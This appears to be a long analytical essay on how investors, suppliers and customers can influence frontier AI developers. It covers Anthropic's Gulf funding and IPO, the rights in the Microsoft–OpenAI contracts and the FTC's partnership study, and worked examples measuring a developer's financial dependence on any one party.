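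In November it became hard to argue that Anthropic needed Gulf money in particular. The company received about $91.6 billion from its public offering (Anthropic, 2026), including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, none of them a Gulf fund. The total, before fees, exceeded the $100 billion that Amodei had thought was available in the whole Middle East sixteen months earlier. Gulf News, Varghese's paper, relayed a Bloomberg report that investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer. Investors in a popular offering often ask for more than they want, so the real surplus was smaller, but it was surely large enough to replace MGX's money.

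*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. He calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. So Anthropic needs capital and will probably need more, but by 2026 it didn't need this particular capital.

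In July 2025, Amodei claimed only that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without Gulf investment. That was a reasonable guess, since he could not have known how much the public would pay, but it was out of date within about seven months. A developer should compare values again at every funding round, because the strongest reason for overlooking a conflict may have disappeared since the previous round.

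### Whether a financial stake gives control

The second premise holds in the narrow legal sense, because Anthropic's share classes leave the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in control no matter how much stock a Gulf fund buys.

In the memo, Amodei wrote that an implicit promise to invest in future rounds could give the funds "soft power", making it a bit harder to resist their other requests later. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. Under this kind of soft leverage, a developer changes its behaviour to protect money it hopes for but has not been promised.

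In a hypothetical case, a developer hopes that a fund will invest $2 billion next year. The developer estimates the chance at 80% if it says nothing about the fund's government and 30% if it publishes a report criticising that government. Publishing would then cost the developer an expected $1 billion (50% of $2 billion), even though the fund has asked for nothing and its contract gives it no rights. If other investors would replace 90% of any lost investment, the expected cost falls to $100 million. Soft leverage therefore depends mostly on how easily the developer could replace the money.

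MGX has invested in Anthropic at least four times, and its holding is bigger than the February figure of $900 million suggests. According to Varghese, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the stake showed a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic's first day of trading. A $900 million investment would have had to grow more than twentyfold in nine months to gain that much, but Anthropic's valuation rose only about two and a half times between February and May. Most of the gain must therefore come from shares that MGX bought at other times.

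"Purely financial" is also a loose description of MGX, which is close to a strategic investor whatever voting rights its Anthropic shares carry. The fund and its partners own Aligned Data Centers, and MGX has a stake in SpaceX, which leases out computing capacity. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. If MGX became unhappy with Anthropic, it could make its next investment in a competitor and still have a stake in the industry.

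Nobody has publicly shown a Gulf fund changing one of Anthropic's decisions. But soft leverage would leave little evidence, because it works through things the developer decides not to do. For example, the May policy paper does not discuss Abu Dhabi. That could be the result of soft leverage, or the paper may simply have been meant to cover China, and an outsider couldn't tell which from reading it. Staff who had seen earlier drafts could. When a public statement touches on an investor's government, a developer could give its board the earlier drafts.

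The public offering has probably weakened this leverage, since Anthropic can now raise money from investors who will never meet its executives.

### Whether money differs from data centres

The third premise is the strongest of the four. A government with a cluster of AI chips on its territory can seize the machines or demand access to them, and if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stored there, it can try to copy them. A foreign shareholder can do none of these things. Gulf states also have plenty of money. MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion, $4 billion above its target. Advanced chips are harder for them to get because they have needed American export licences.

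Amodei took the same view of customers. He thought selling Claude in the region was entirely good as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy.

One objection is that profits from Anthropic could help MGX pay for more computing hardware. MGX and its partners committed another $5 billion to expand Aligned, and MGX plans a large computing campus in France with the developer Mistral. But the connection is weak, since a fund with $49 billion could build data centres without Anthropic's help, and a campus in France does not give Abu Dhabi's police control of the chips there.

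The human-rights critics make a different objection, which the third premise doesn't answer. They say that a company that condemns repression should not make repressive rulers richer, wherever the chips are. Amodei had already conceded that Anthropic would make such rulers richer and judged that the benefit to Anthropic outweighed this harm, so the dispute is over how much weight the harm deserves. The $20 billion gain gives critics a stronger case than they had in 2025, when the enrichment was still hypothetical.

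### What OpenAI did with the same fund

Premise 4 is right about the rivals. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. Kurko notes that an Emirati state-owned investment group also backed the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI launched in January 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk accompanied President Trump on his Middle East tour that May, but no one from Anthropic did.

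OpenAI took Emirati money both for the company and for its computing, while Anthropic set out to take it only for the company. If Anthropic had refused, Abu Dhabi would still own part of two frontier developers, which reduces what a refusal could have achieved. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they all take the money and each can say it had no choice. A refusal would at least have let Anthropic criticise authoritarian governments without being open to Biddle's reply.

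The comparison method also favors developers that have promised little, which is a flaw. A developer that has said little about democracy will find few conflicts that could hurt its reputation, yet it enriches Abu Dhabi just as much and is open to the same pressure. Developers should judge enrichment and pressure by what the deal does, whether or not they have published a view on the matter.

### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgement

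Anthropic went from ruling out Saudi money to seeking investment from Emirati and Qatari funds in little more than a year. There was an argument for each decision, but taken together, it looks as if the company relaxed its limits whenever the sums grew.

A developer that fixed a rule in advance would write it before anyone offered money, much as the Australian guide recommends that start-ups settle their deal-breakers early. The rule would also weaken soft leverage, because a developer that has ruled out a fund's next investment has no reason to please that fund. Anthropic already applies a fixed ownership test to customers because authoritarian states can compel the companies they control, and that reason would apply to some investors too.

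Simple rules work badly in borderline cases. A developer that banned money from undemocratic states would have to decide whether to include Singapore, where the same party has governed since independence. GIC and Temasek, both Singaporean state investors, took part in the February round. A ban also could not stop a fund from buying shares on the stock market. A company and its banks can decline to allot shares to a fund in a public offering, but anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq since November 19.

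The rule should probably depend on the kind of conflict between the other party's aims and the developer's values. A developer could refuse any investor that asks for a say over models or for a data centre in the investor's own country, cap the stake held by funds tied to governments the developer condemns, and use judgement when the problem is purely reputational. The memo's rule against building data centres in authoritarian states is already of this kind, and outsiders can check whether it is followed.

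The cap has to cover an investor's total holding. A limit of 3% of any one round would have allowed an investment of up to $900 million in February. That would probably have permitted MGX's investment, and MGX could then have bought a similar share of every later round.

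## Reading the rights an investor asks for

A cap on shares limits how much of a developer an investor can own, but not the rights the investor can get by contract. The developer should check which decisions about its models each right in the deal could let the investor influence.

An investor's rights are rarely all in one document. Anthropic's filing for its public offering came with 33 exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). They include five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. A director who read only the investors' rights agreement would miss any terms those three companies had negotiated in the financing agreements.

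### Rights over the company

Shareholders with votes choose directors and approve mergers and charter changes. They don't vote on when to release a model, so their votes affect that decision only through the directors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts Amazon and Google's combined share of Anthropic at about 28.4%, generally without voting rights.

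A board seat gives an investor more influence over releases, because directors vote on any release that needs the board's approval. Directors owe their duties to the developer even if an investor chose them, but a director who also works for a supplier has a conflict of interest. An observer seat lets the investor's representative attend board meetings and usually speak, but not vote. If the board hears that safety tests will delay a launch by two months, the observer learns this before any customer does and can call the chief executive that evening to object.

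Investors often have a good reason to want a veto right. In the earlier example, a fund paid $2 billion for a fifth of a company with 100 million shares. If the other owners could issue another 100 million shares to themselves at $1 each, the fund's stake would fall to a tenth, worth about $1 billion. A veto over new shares protects the fund from that. But the fund could also use it to block a funding round that would bring in a replacement investor, and the developer might have to offer a concession, such as an earlier release, to get the fund's consent.

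A right of first refusal on a sale lets an investor match any outside offer for the company. Suppose a developer is worth either $40 billion or $60 billion. An outside bidder doesn't know which, so it offers $50 billion. The investor has seen the accounts and knows. If the company is worth $60 billion, the investor matches the offer. If it is worth $40 billion, the investor lets the bidder overpay by $10 billion. Sensible bidders expect this and offer little or stay away, which gives the investor strong influence over who controls the models.

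In that example, the investor's advantage comes from its information rights, which entitle it to accounts, budgets and forecasts. These rights are among the most common terms in an investors' rights agreement, according to the model agreement from the US venture capital association, NVCA (2024). Another common term is the right to buy shares in later rounds. An investor that has put in $2 billion and can't easily sell its shares wants to know whether the company is running out of money, so a request for quarterly accounts is no cause for concern. The risk is greater if the investor also builds AI models and its own model team can see the reports.

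### Rights over the models

Strategic investors often get further rights through commercial contracts. A consultation right requires the developer to hear the investor's view before making certain decisions. The investor can't block a decision, but can delay it if the contract sets no deadline for a reply.

An exclusivity term stops the developer from buying from, or selling through, the investor's competitors. A parity term is milder and requires the developer to treat the investor's sales channel no worse than its own. A cloud company asks for parity because it doesn't want to sell last year's model while the developer sells this year's on its own website.

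A licence to the models lets the investor use them in its own products and gives it some protection if it depends on the developer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development to OpenAI and "taking a massive dependency" on it, according to GeekWire, so he wanted access to the resulting intellectual property. The danger for the developer is that its decision to withhold or withdraw a model may not bind a company that already has a licence to it.

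### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The best public evidence on the rights cloud companies have obtained comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer regulator. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide their partnership agreements, including side letters, and documents showing each cloud company's influence over its partner's product launches, pricing and staffing. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The companies supplied material through September 2024.

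Staff published their findings in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They took the sums from public reporting:

| Partnership | Invested | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
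| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. The figures are now old. Amazon added $5 billion in April 2026 and may invest $20 billion more, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

The study's more valuable findings come from the companies' own documents. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Several partnerships limited what the developer could offer to rival cloud companies.

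One parity term effectively required a developer to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as it sold directly, so it could not release a new model to its own customers before launching it there. If the cloud company needed three weeks to install a model, the developer's customers would wait three weeks too. A developer that wanted to try a new model on a few hundred of its own customers first, as a precaution, might also breach the contract, unless the contract made an exception for safety testing.

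The cloud companies also learned much about their partners. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one partnership allowed the companies to place employees in each other's teams, and one company described such employees as the main way of passing on technical knowledge. A cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure, which is useful information when deciding where to build data centres.

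At least one cloud company could also see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on those outputs. The FTC did not disclose which partnership allowed this. Anthropic gives a similar practice, distillation, as a reason for refusing Chinese-owned customers.

The law required staff to protect the companies' trade secrets, so they removed names, prices and the size of discounts. They also blacked out the words that matter most for influence screening. For example, the published text shows that one partnership gave a cloud company input, but not what the input was about. Staff added that companies had used these rights to varying extents, but published no example of a decision that changed as a result.

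In a blog post about the study, the FTC left open the question of how cloud companies share information among their investment, cloud and AI development teams. A developer can ask its investor that question before signing.

Two commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from its fifth section, where staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, which staff had hedged heavily, but it does not affect the description of the contracts, which is the part that matters for due diligence.

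Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns and valued the report for describing the partnerships in more detail than anyone had published before. Holyoak also saw a gap in the report and suggested future study of whether agreements between cloud companies and developers contain terms or design requirements that change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech.

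Holyoak was worried about the censorship of particular viewpoints, but the point applies more widely. A cloud company could make its distribution contract depend on which requests a model refuses, or on how it answers questions about the company's products. Such a term would affect the model's behaviour without involving the board, and the staff's list of key terms doesn't include it. A developer should look for terms like this in every commercial contract with an investor.

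### Microsoft and OpenAI's board in November 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had a licence to its technology. Yet nobody told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in advance that OpenAI's board would fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Nadella testified to this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and said he never got a clear explanation, The Next Web reports. If Microsoft had a right to advance notice of important decisions, either the right did not cover this one or the board ignored it.

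Microsoft still had a lot of influence over what happened next. Within about a day it had a plan to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its staff, according to The American Bazaar. In an interview that week, which the FTC quotes, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, computing power and data.

The licence made the plan credible because researchers who moved to Microsoft could carry on with much of the same work instead of rebuilding the models from scratch. This left the board with little to bargain with. A right to use software thus helped Microsoft influence who ran OpenAI, even though the licence contained nothing about the chief executive.

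Pressure also came from OpenAI's employees, most of whom had threatened to leave. Microsoft's motives were partly defensive. Nadella feared that Altman or members of the team would start a rival or join one such as Google, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Courthouse News reports that Altman returned within days and that three of the four directors who had approved his firing resigned.

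Nadella and Altman also exchanged messages about who should join the new board. Nadella admitted opposing one candidate, Diane Greene, because of her ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer told reporters Nadella had confirmed personally vetting and approving the new directors, but this is one side's account in a lawsuit. The admission about Greene is narrower but better evidence. It shows that a chief executive whose company had no seat on the board objected to a candidate for commercial reasons. Greene did not join, but Nadella's objection may not have been the reason.

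Microsoft then took a non-voting observer seat on the new board and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. The FTC notes that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI after giving up the seat, and that a spokesperson promised regular stakeholder meetings.

One of those regulators, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), spent 15 months on the case. The CMA's summary distinguishes three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that the regulator could not review the partnership as a merger. According to MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025), the CMA reasoned that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material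 influence over OpenAI but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

A CMA official warned that the decision was only about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. Developers need a stricter test than the one that ended the British case, because influence screening is meant to find any party with a high degree of influence over policy, whether or not it has control.

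### The October 2025 agreement

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, but it needed Microsoft's approval, which gave Microsoft a veto in practice. OpenAI also stood to lose as much as $10 billion of funding if it did not finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a deal on October 28. Microsoft (2025) valued its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft did not say in its announcement how many votes came with the stake. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032.

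Some of those rights depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had described as AI that matches or beats humans at most economically valuable cognitive work. Before the deal, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this power as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Under the new terms, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue afterwards. This protection for Microsoft was reasonable, since OpenAI would otherwise have been judging a question on which it stood to gain billions.

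The agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft said in its announcement that this research included models "intended for internal deployment or research only." Microsoft could therefore have some right to a model that OpenAI kept internal because it judged the model too dangerous to release. The announcement did not specify what Microsoft could do with such a model. Microsoft promised "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI, but the announcement did not specify who would decide what was appropriate.

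OpenAI gained freedom in other areas. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI could now sell access to US national-security customers on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if the models met certain capability criteria. These permissions suggest that the earlier contract restricted both activities. But OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August, so the contract must have allowed such releases at least with Microsoft's consent.

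### The April 2026 changes

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced another set of terms on April 27, only six months later.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access through its programming interface only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but products normally ship first on Azure |
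| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |

Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a cap that *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes as unspecified.

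Declaring AGI no longer affects these payments, which removes one reason for either company to argue over how capable a model is. Microsoft keeps some influence over release timing, because OpenAI's products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft did not mention the research rights or the expert panel in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Microsoft still has a claim on OpenAI's unreleased models.

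This history should encourage developers because it shows that an investor's rights can shrink. OpenAI went from a single permitted cloud provider to a free choice of providers in less than seven years. But it had to give something in return for each change, and it got the widest freedom only after it had other very large backers.

### Whether the rights changed any decisions

Showing that an investor's right influenced a developer requires evidence that the right existed, that the investor used it, and that the developer then decided differently. The public record has good evidence of the first but little of the other two. The FTC's study proves that many rights existed. Nadella's testimony shows an investor using influence, though mostly without a formal right. The October 2025 agreement is probably the clearest case of a right changing an outcome, since OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent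 and accepted terms that Microsoft wanted. But both sides made concessions, and the decision concerned OpenAI's structure and contracts. None of this evidence shows that Microsoft made OpenAI release a model early or skip a test.

The lack of such evidence is only weak reassurance, because a veto, like soft leverage, can work without a trace if the developer never proposes the plan. Parts of contracts also stay secret even after a company goes public. Rijo found that Anthropic's exhibits withheld the revenue targets behind Google's funding and the prices of its chips. US rules let companies withhold information they consider private and not material.

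Investors can also influence a developer without any formal right to do so. The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reports that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models before the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026. The timing does not show that his concerns led to the government's action. Such pressure can also be good for safety, since an investor may notice a danger that the developer has missed.

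Showing the board earlier drafts would help with release plans as well as public statements. If a plan changes after staff consult an investor, the directors can ask whether the investor's argument was about the model or money.

| Right | Decision it could reach | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Who sits on the board | Enough votes, alone or with allies, to choose directors |
| Board seat | Budget, chief executive, major releases | The director also works for a supplier or competitor |
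| Observer seat | Release dates, through early objections | The observer stays for talks about the investor's own contracts |
| Veto right | New funding, a sale, a change of structure | The investor can block the money that would replace its own |
| Consultation right | Whatever the contract lists | No deadline for the investor's reply |
| Information right | Pricing and product plans | The investor's own AI team sees the reports |
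| Exclusivity or parity | Where and when a model launches | No exception for safety testing or a limited release |
| Licence to models | Withholding or withdrawing a model | It covers unreleased models |
| First refusal | Who buys the developer or supplies its computing | No end date, combined with access to the accounts |

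## Measuring dependence on one investor, supplier or customer

An investor with no board seat, veto or consultation right can still change what a developer does, because it can stop providing money. Similarly, a supplier can rent its chips to someone else, and a customer can move to a competitor. None of them has to make an explicit threat, because if executives expect to lose a quarter of the company's revenue by delaying a model, they will consider that when they set the release date.

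How much pressure an investor, supplier or customer can put on a developer depends on how much its leaving would hurt the developer. The developer can estimate this with five measures, before it signs a deal and again whenever the deal grows.

| Measure | How to work it out | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | The customer's payments over the past year, divided by all revenue | Several customers may have the same owner |
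| Share of computing capacity | The supplier's part of all the capacity in use | Only one supplier may have a cluster big enough to train the next model |
| Share of uncommitted funding | Of the money the developer plans to raise but nobody is bound to pay, the part it expects from this investor | Promised money may have conditions |
| Months of cash left | Cash divided by the yearly loss after the party leaves, times 12 | Costs may not fall when revenue does |
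| Time to replace | Months until somebody else could provide the same money or chips | A rushed replacement costs more |

The developer should compare how many months its cash would last with how many months it would take to replace the investor, supplier or customer. If the cash would run out first, that party can in effect shut the developer down.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has $6 billion in cash, $10 billion in yearly revenue and $12 billion in yearly costs. It loses $2 billion a year, so its cash lasts 36 months. One customer provides 25% of revenue, or $2.5 billion, at a 60% margin. Serving that customer costs $1 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion.

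If the customer leaves, revenue falls to $7.5 billion and costs fall to $11 billion. The yearly loss rises to $3.5 billion, and the cash lasts about 21 months. An investor has also promised a further $4 billion, which changes the picture a lot:

| | Customer stays | Customer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays the $4 billion | 60 months | 34 months |
| Investor does not pay | 36 months | 21 months |

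Now the customer says it will leave unless the developer releases a new model before safety testing is finished. The developer thinks it would need 18 months to replace the lost business. Refusing would therefore cost it about $2.25 billion in profit, whether or not the investor pays.

With 34 months of cash, the developer can afford that. With 21 months, it would have only three months left when the new business arrived, and potential investors would know it was desperate. Its directors would be much more likely to give in, even if they thought the tests were worth more than $2.25 billion.

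The 60% margin holds only if the developer can stop paying for the computing power the customer used. If it has already promised to pay for that capacity, its costs stay at $12 billion and its loss rises to $4.5 billion. Its cash then lasts 16 months, less time than it needs to replace the customer.

The investor's promise can also depend on the customer. Suppose the $4 billion is payable only while revenue over the preceding year is at least $9 billion. If the customer left, the developer's revenue would fall below that threshold in about five months, and the investor could withhold the money. The customer's departure would then reduce the time before the developer runs out of cash from 60 months to 21, rather than to 34. A developer that measured its dependence on each party separately would overlook this effect.

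These figures apply only if the developer does nothing in response. It could last longer by spending less on training new models, though it might then fall behind its competitors.

### Large customers

Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Revenue has been less concentrated in 2026. The five biggest customers have provided about 25% of it, and none has provided more than 10%.

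Losing the two big customers in 2025 would have hurt Anthropic less than their share of revenue suggests. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relays Reuters' figures from a draft of the filing: revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, an operating loss of $8.06 billion, and $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at year-end. If Anthropic was using up cash at about the rate of its operating loss, that money would have lasted about 30 months, or about 27 months without the two customers and with no savings on costs. Revenue covered only around a third of operating expenses, so Anthropic depended far more on its investors than on any customer.

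Anthropic did not name the two customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeats a guess by some investors that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both tools also offer competing models, so their users can easily switch away from Claude. If the guess is right, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was one of Anthropic's largest customers in the same year that it became an investor and signed a large computing contract. A developer should add those roles together when it measures dependence.

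Anthropic's dependence on Amazon and Google should be measured in the same way. McEachran reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through their cloud platforms, and the share was 48% in 2026. PitchBook (2026) warned before the public filing that if either company reduced its commitment, it would hurt both Anthropic's sales and its ability to attract shareholders.

The 48% overstates what Anthropic would lose if the two platforms stopped selling Claude. Anthropic has direct contracts with customers it reaches through the clouds, and pays the cloud company a fee (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Some of those customers would presumably keep buying from Anthropic directly.

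A developer can also depend on a group of customers, none of whom is powerful alone. Customers that Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). At the third quarter's revenue of $17 billion, that share would be roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, so it has a financial reason to be lenient even if no customer demands it.

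OpenAI's revenue probably depends less on any single customer, because many individuals pay for ChatGPT. Its funding is more concentrated, with Amazon alone promising about 41% of the money in OpenAI's 2026 round.

### Computing power

Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Customers have committed to spending far less. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver as of June, and says the company is offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending.

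The biggest direct suppliers have very different contracts. The cloud minimums and yearly averages below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The SpaceXAI figures and most of the exit terms come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Commitment | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
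| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft does the same, or for any capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference. These minimums are the fixed costs that made the worked example worse, because losing a customer would not reduce them.

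Anthropic and SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, can each end their supply arrangement at short notice. This gives Anthropic flexibility but makes its supply less secure, especially because SpaceXAI builds competing models that could use the same chips. A contract that is hard for the developer to leave at least gives it a more secure supply. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, SpaceXAI's computing power would cost it about $3.1 billion a month, more than the average monthly minimums for the three big clouds combined. Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum with those clouds, so SpaceXAI's true share of its computing power is unclear. That share is still surely large, and SpaceXAI could withdraw some of the computing power by about April 2027.

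The time needed to replace a supplier is harder to judge, because a new supplier needs time to build what it has sold. Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which suggests that suppliers are easy to find. However, Zinner reports that one large order of Google's TPU chips will arrive only between 2028 and 2031.

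Computing capacity that is available immediately is expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing. That gives a rough idea of what it costs to replace a supplier quickly.

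For now, losing any single customer would not quickly bankrupt Anthropic. Sean puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion at the end of September, before any money from the public offering. If Anthropic lost a customer worth 10% of revenue and cut no costs, it would lose about $9 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and the cash would last more than 14 years. This ignores the growth in its computing bills, so the cash would actually run out much sooner.

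A fall in demand across the whole industry could do more damage. Amodei said in a December 2025 interview that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it could still pay if demand were weak. This is a sensible way to limit dependence, but Anthropic signed most of its largest commitments after that interview, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it still plans so cautiously.

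### Conditional funding

An investor's promised money counts for less if the investor can refuse to pay it. One example is Google's conditional promise to Anthropic, which Nolan and Rijo put at $30 billion and Zinner at $20 billion.

According to Zinner, Anthropic's access to the money from Google depends partly on its revenue over the preceding 12 months and partly on conditions in certain computing agreements with other companies. Google can defer the money tied to revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets in the past, and it had drawn none of the money by June 30.

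A revenue target can affect safety decisions even if the funding terms don't cover safety. Suppose $5 billion of an investor's funding depends on a developer reaching $60 billion of revenue, and the developer expects $62 billion. Delaying a model by three months for more testing would cost $3 billion in sales, which would reduce revenue to $59 billion and let the investor hold back the $5 billion. The delay would then affect $8 billion instead of $3 billion, although the $5 billion might only arrive late. If the developer expected $80 billion of revenue, the same delay wouldn't put the funding at risk. Anthropic's own targets remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to them.

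Amazon has tied funding for Anthropic to milestones for computing capacity. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, less than the $20 billion in earlier reports. Zinner writes that Anthropic has to meet the milestones, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes them as delivery milestones for Amazon.

If Cape Fear Advisors is right, a delay in Amazon's data centres would leave Anthropic waiting for both chips and money. The harm might be limited, since Anthropic would also have less to pay for until the chips arrived. But a developer should be wary of any condition on its funding that the investor could cause it to miss.

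SoftBank set a different kind of condition in 2025, when it announced that its $40 billion of funding for OpenAI could fall to $20 billion if the company had not changed its legal structure by December 31. Up to $20 billion was therefore at stake, though *OpenAI has an AGI problem* gives the figure as $10 billion. The deadline also strengthened Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed to restructure. Each month of negotiation brought OpenAI closer to losing SoftBank's money, with no loss to Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft reached an agreement in late October. Microsoft might have got the same terms anyway, but a developer should check whether one party's condition lets another party decide if the money arrives.

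Amazon split its $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026 into $15 billion at once and $35 billion to follow if certain conditions were met. The conditional part was more than a quarter of the $122 billion round, so OpenAI could not safely plan as though it already had that money.

### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier provides the money that its customer uses to buy from it. For example, a chip company lends a developer $1 billion, and the developer immediately spends it on renting the company's chips. The chip company can report $1 billion of sales, while the developer can use the chips but owes $1 billion.

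Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, which owes it a quarterly fee. Under their agreement, Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of those fees by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo quotes a term under which no amount drawn on a note may "be paid in cash". Rijo puts the leases at $161.2 billion, so the notes could cover about a quarter of that amount.

Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest a year, and those issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract carry 13%. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it. If Anthropic left a $1 billion note unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

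The arrangement increases Anthropic's dependence on Broadcom, because Anthropic can use the credit only to rent Broadcom's equipment. It could spend a $42 billion bank loan on another company's chips, or on salaries while it looked for a new supplier. If Anthropic fell out with Broadcom, it could lose the equipment and the credit at the same time.

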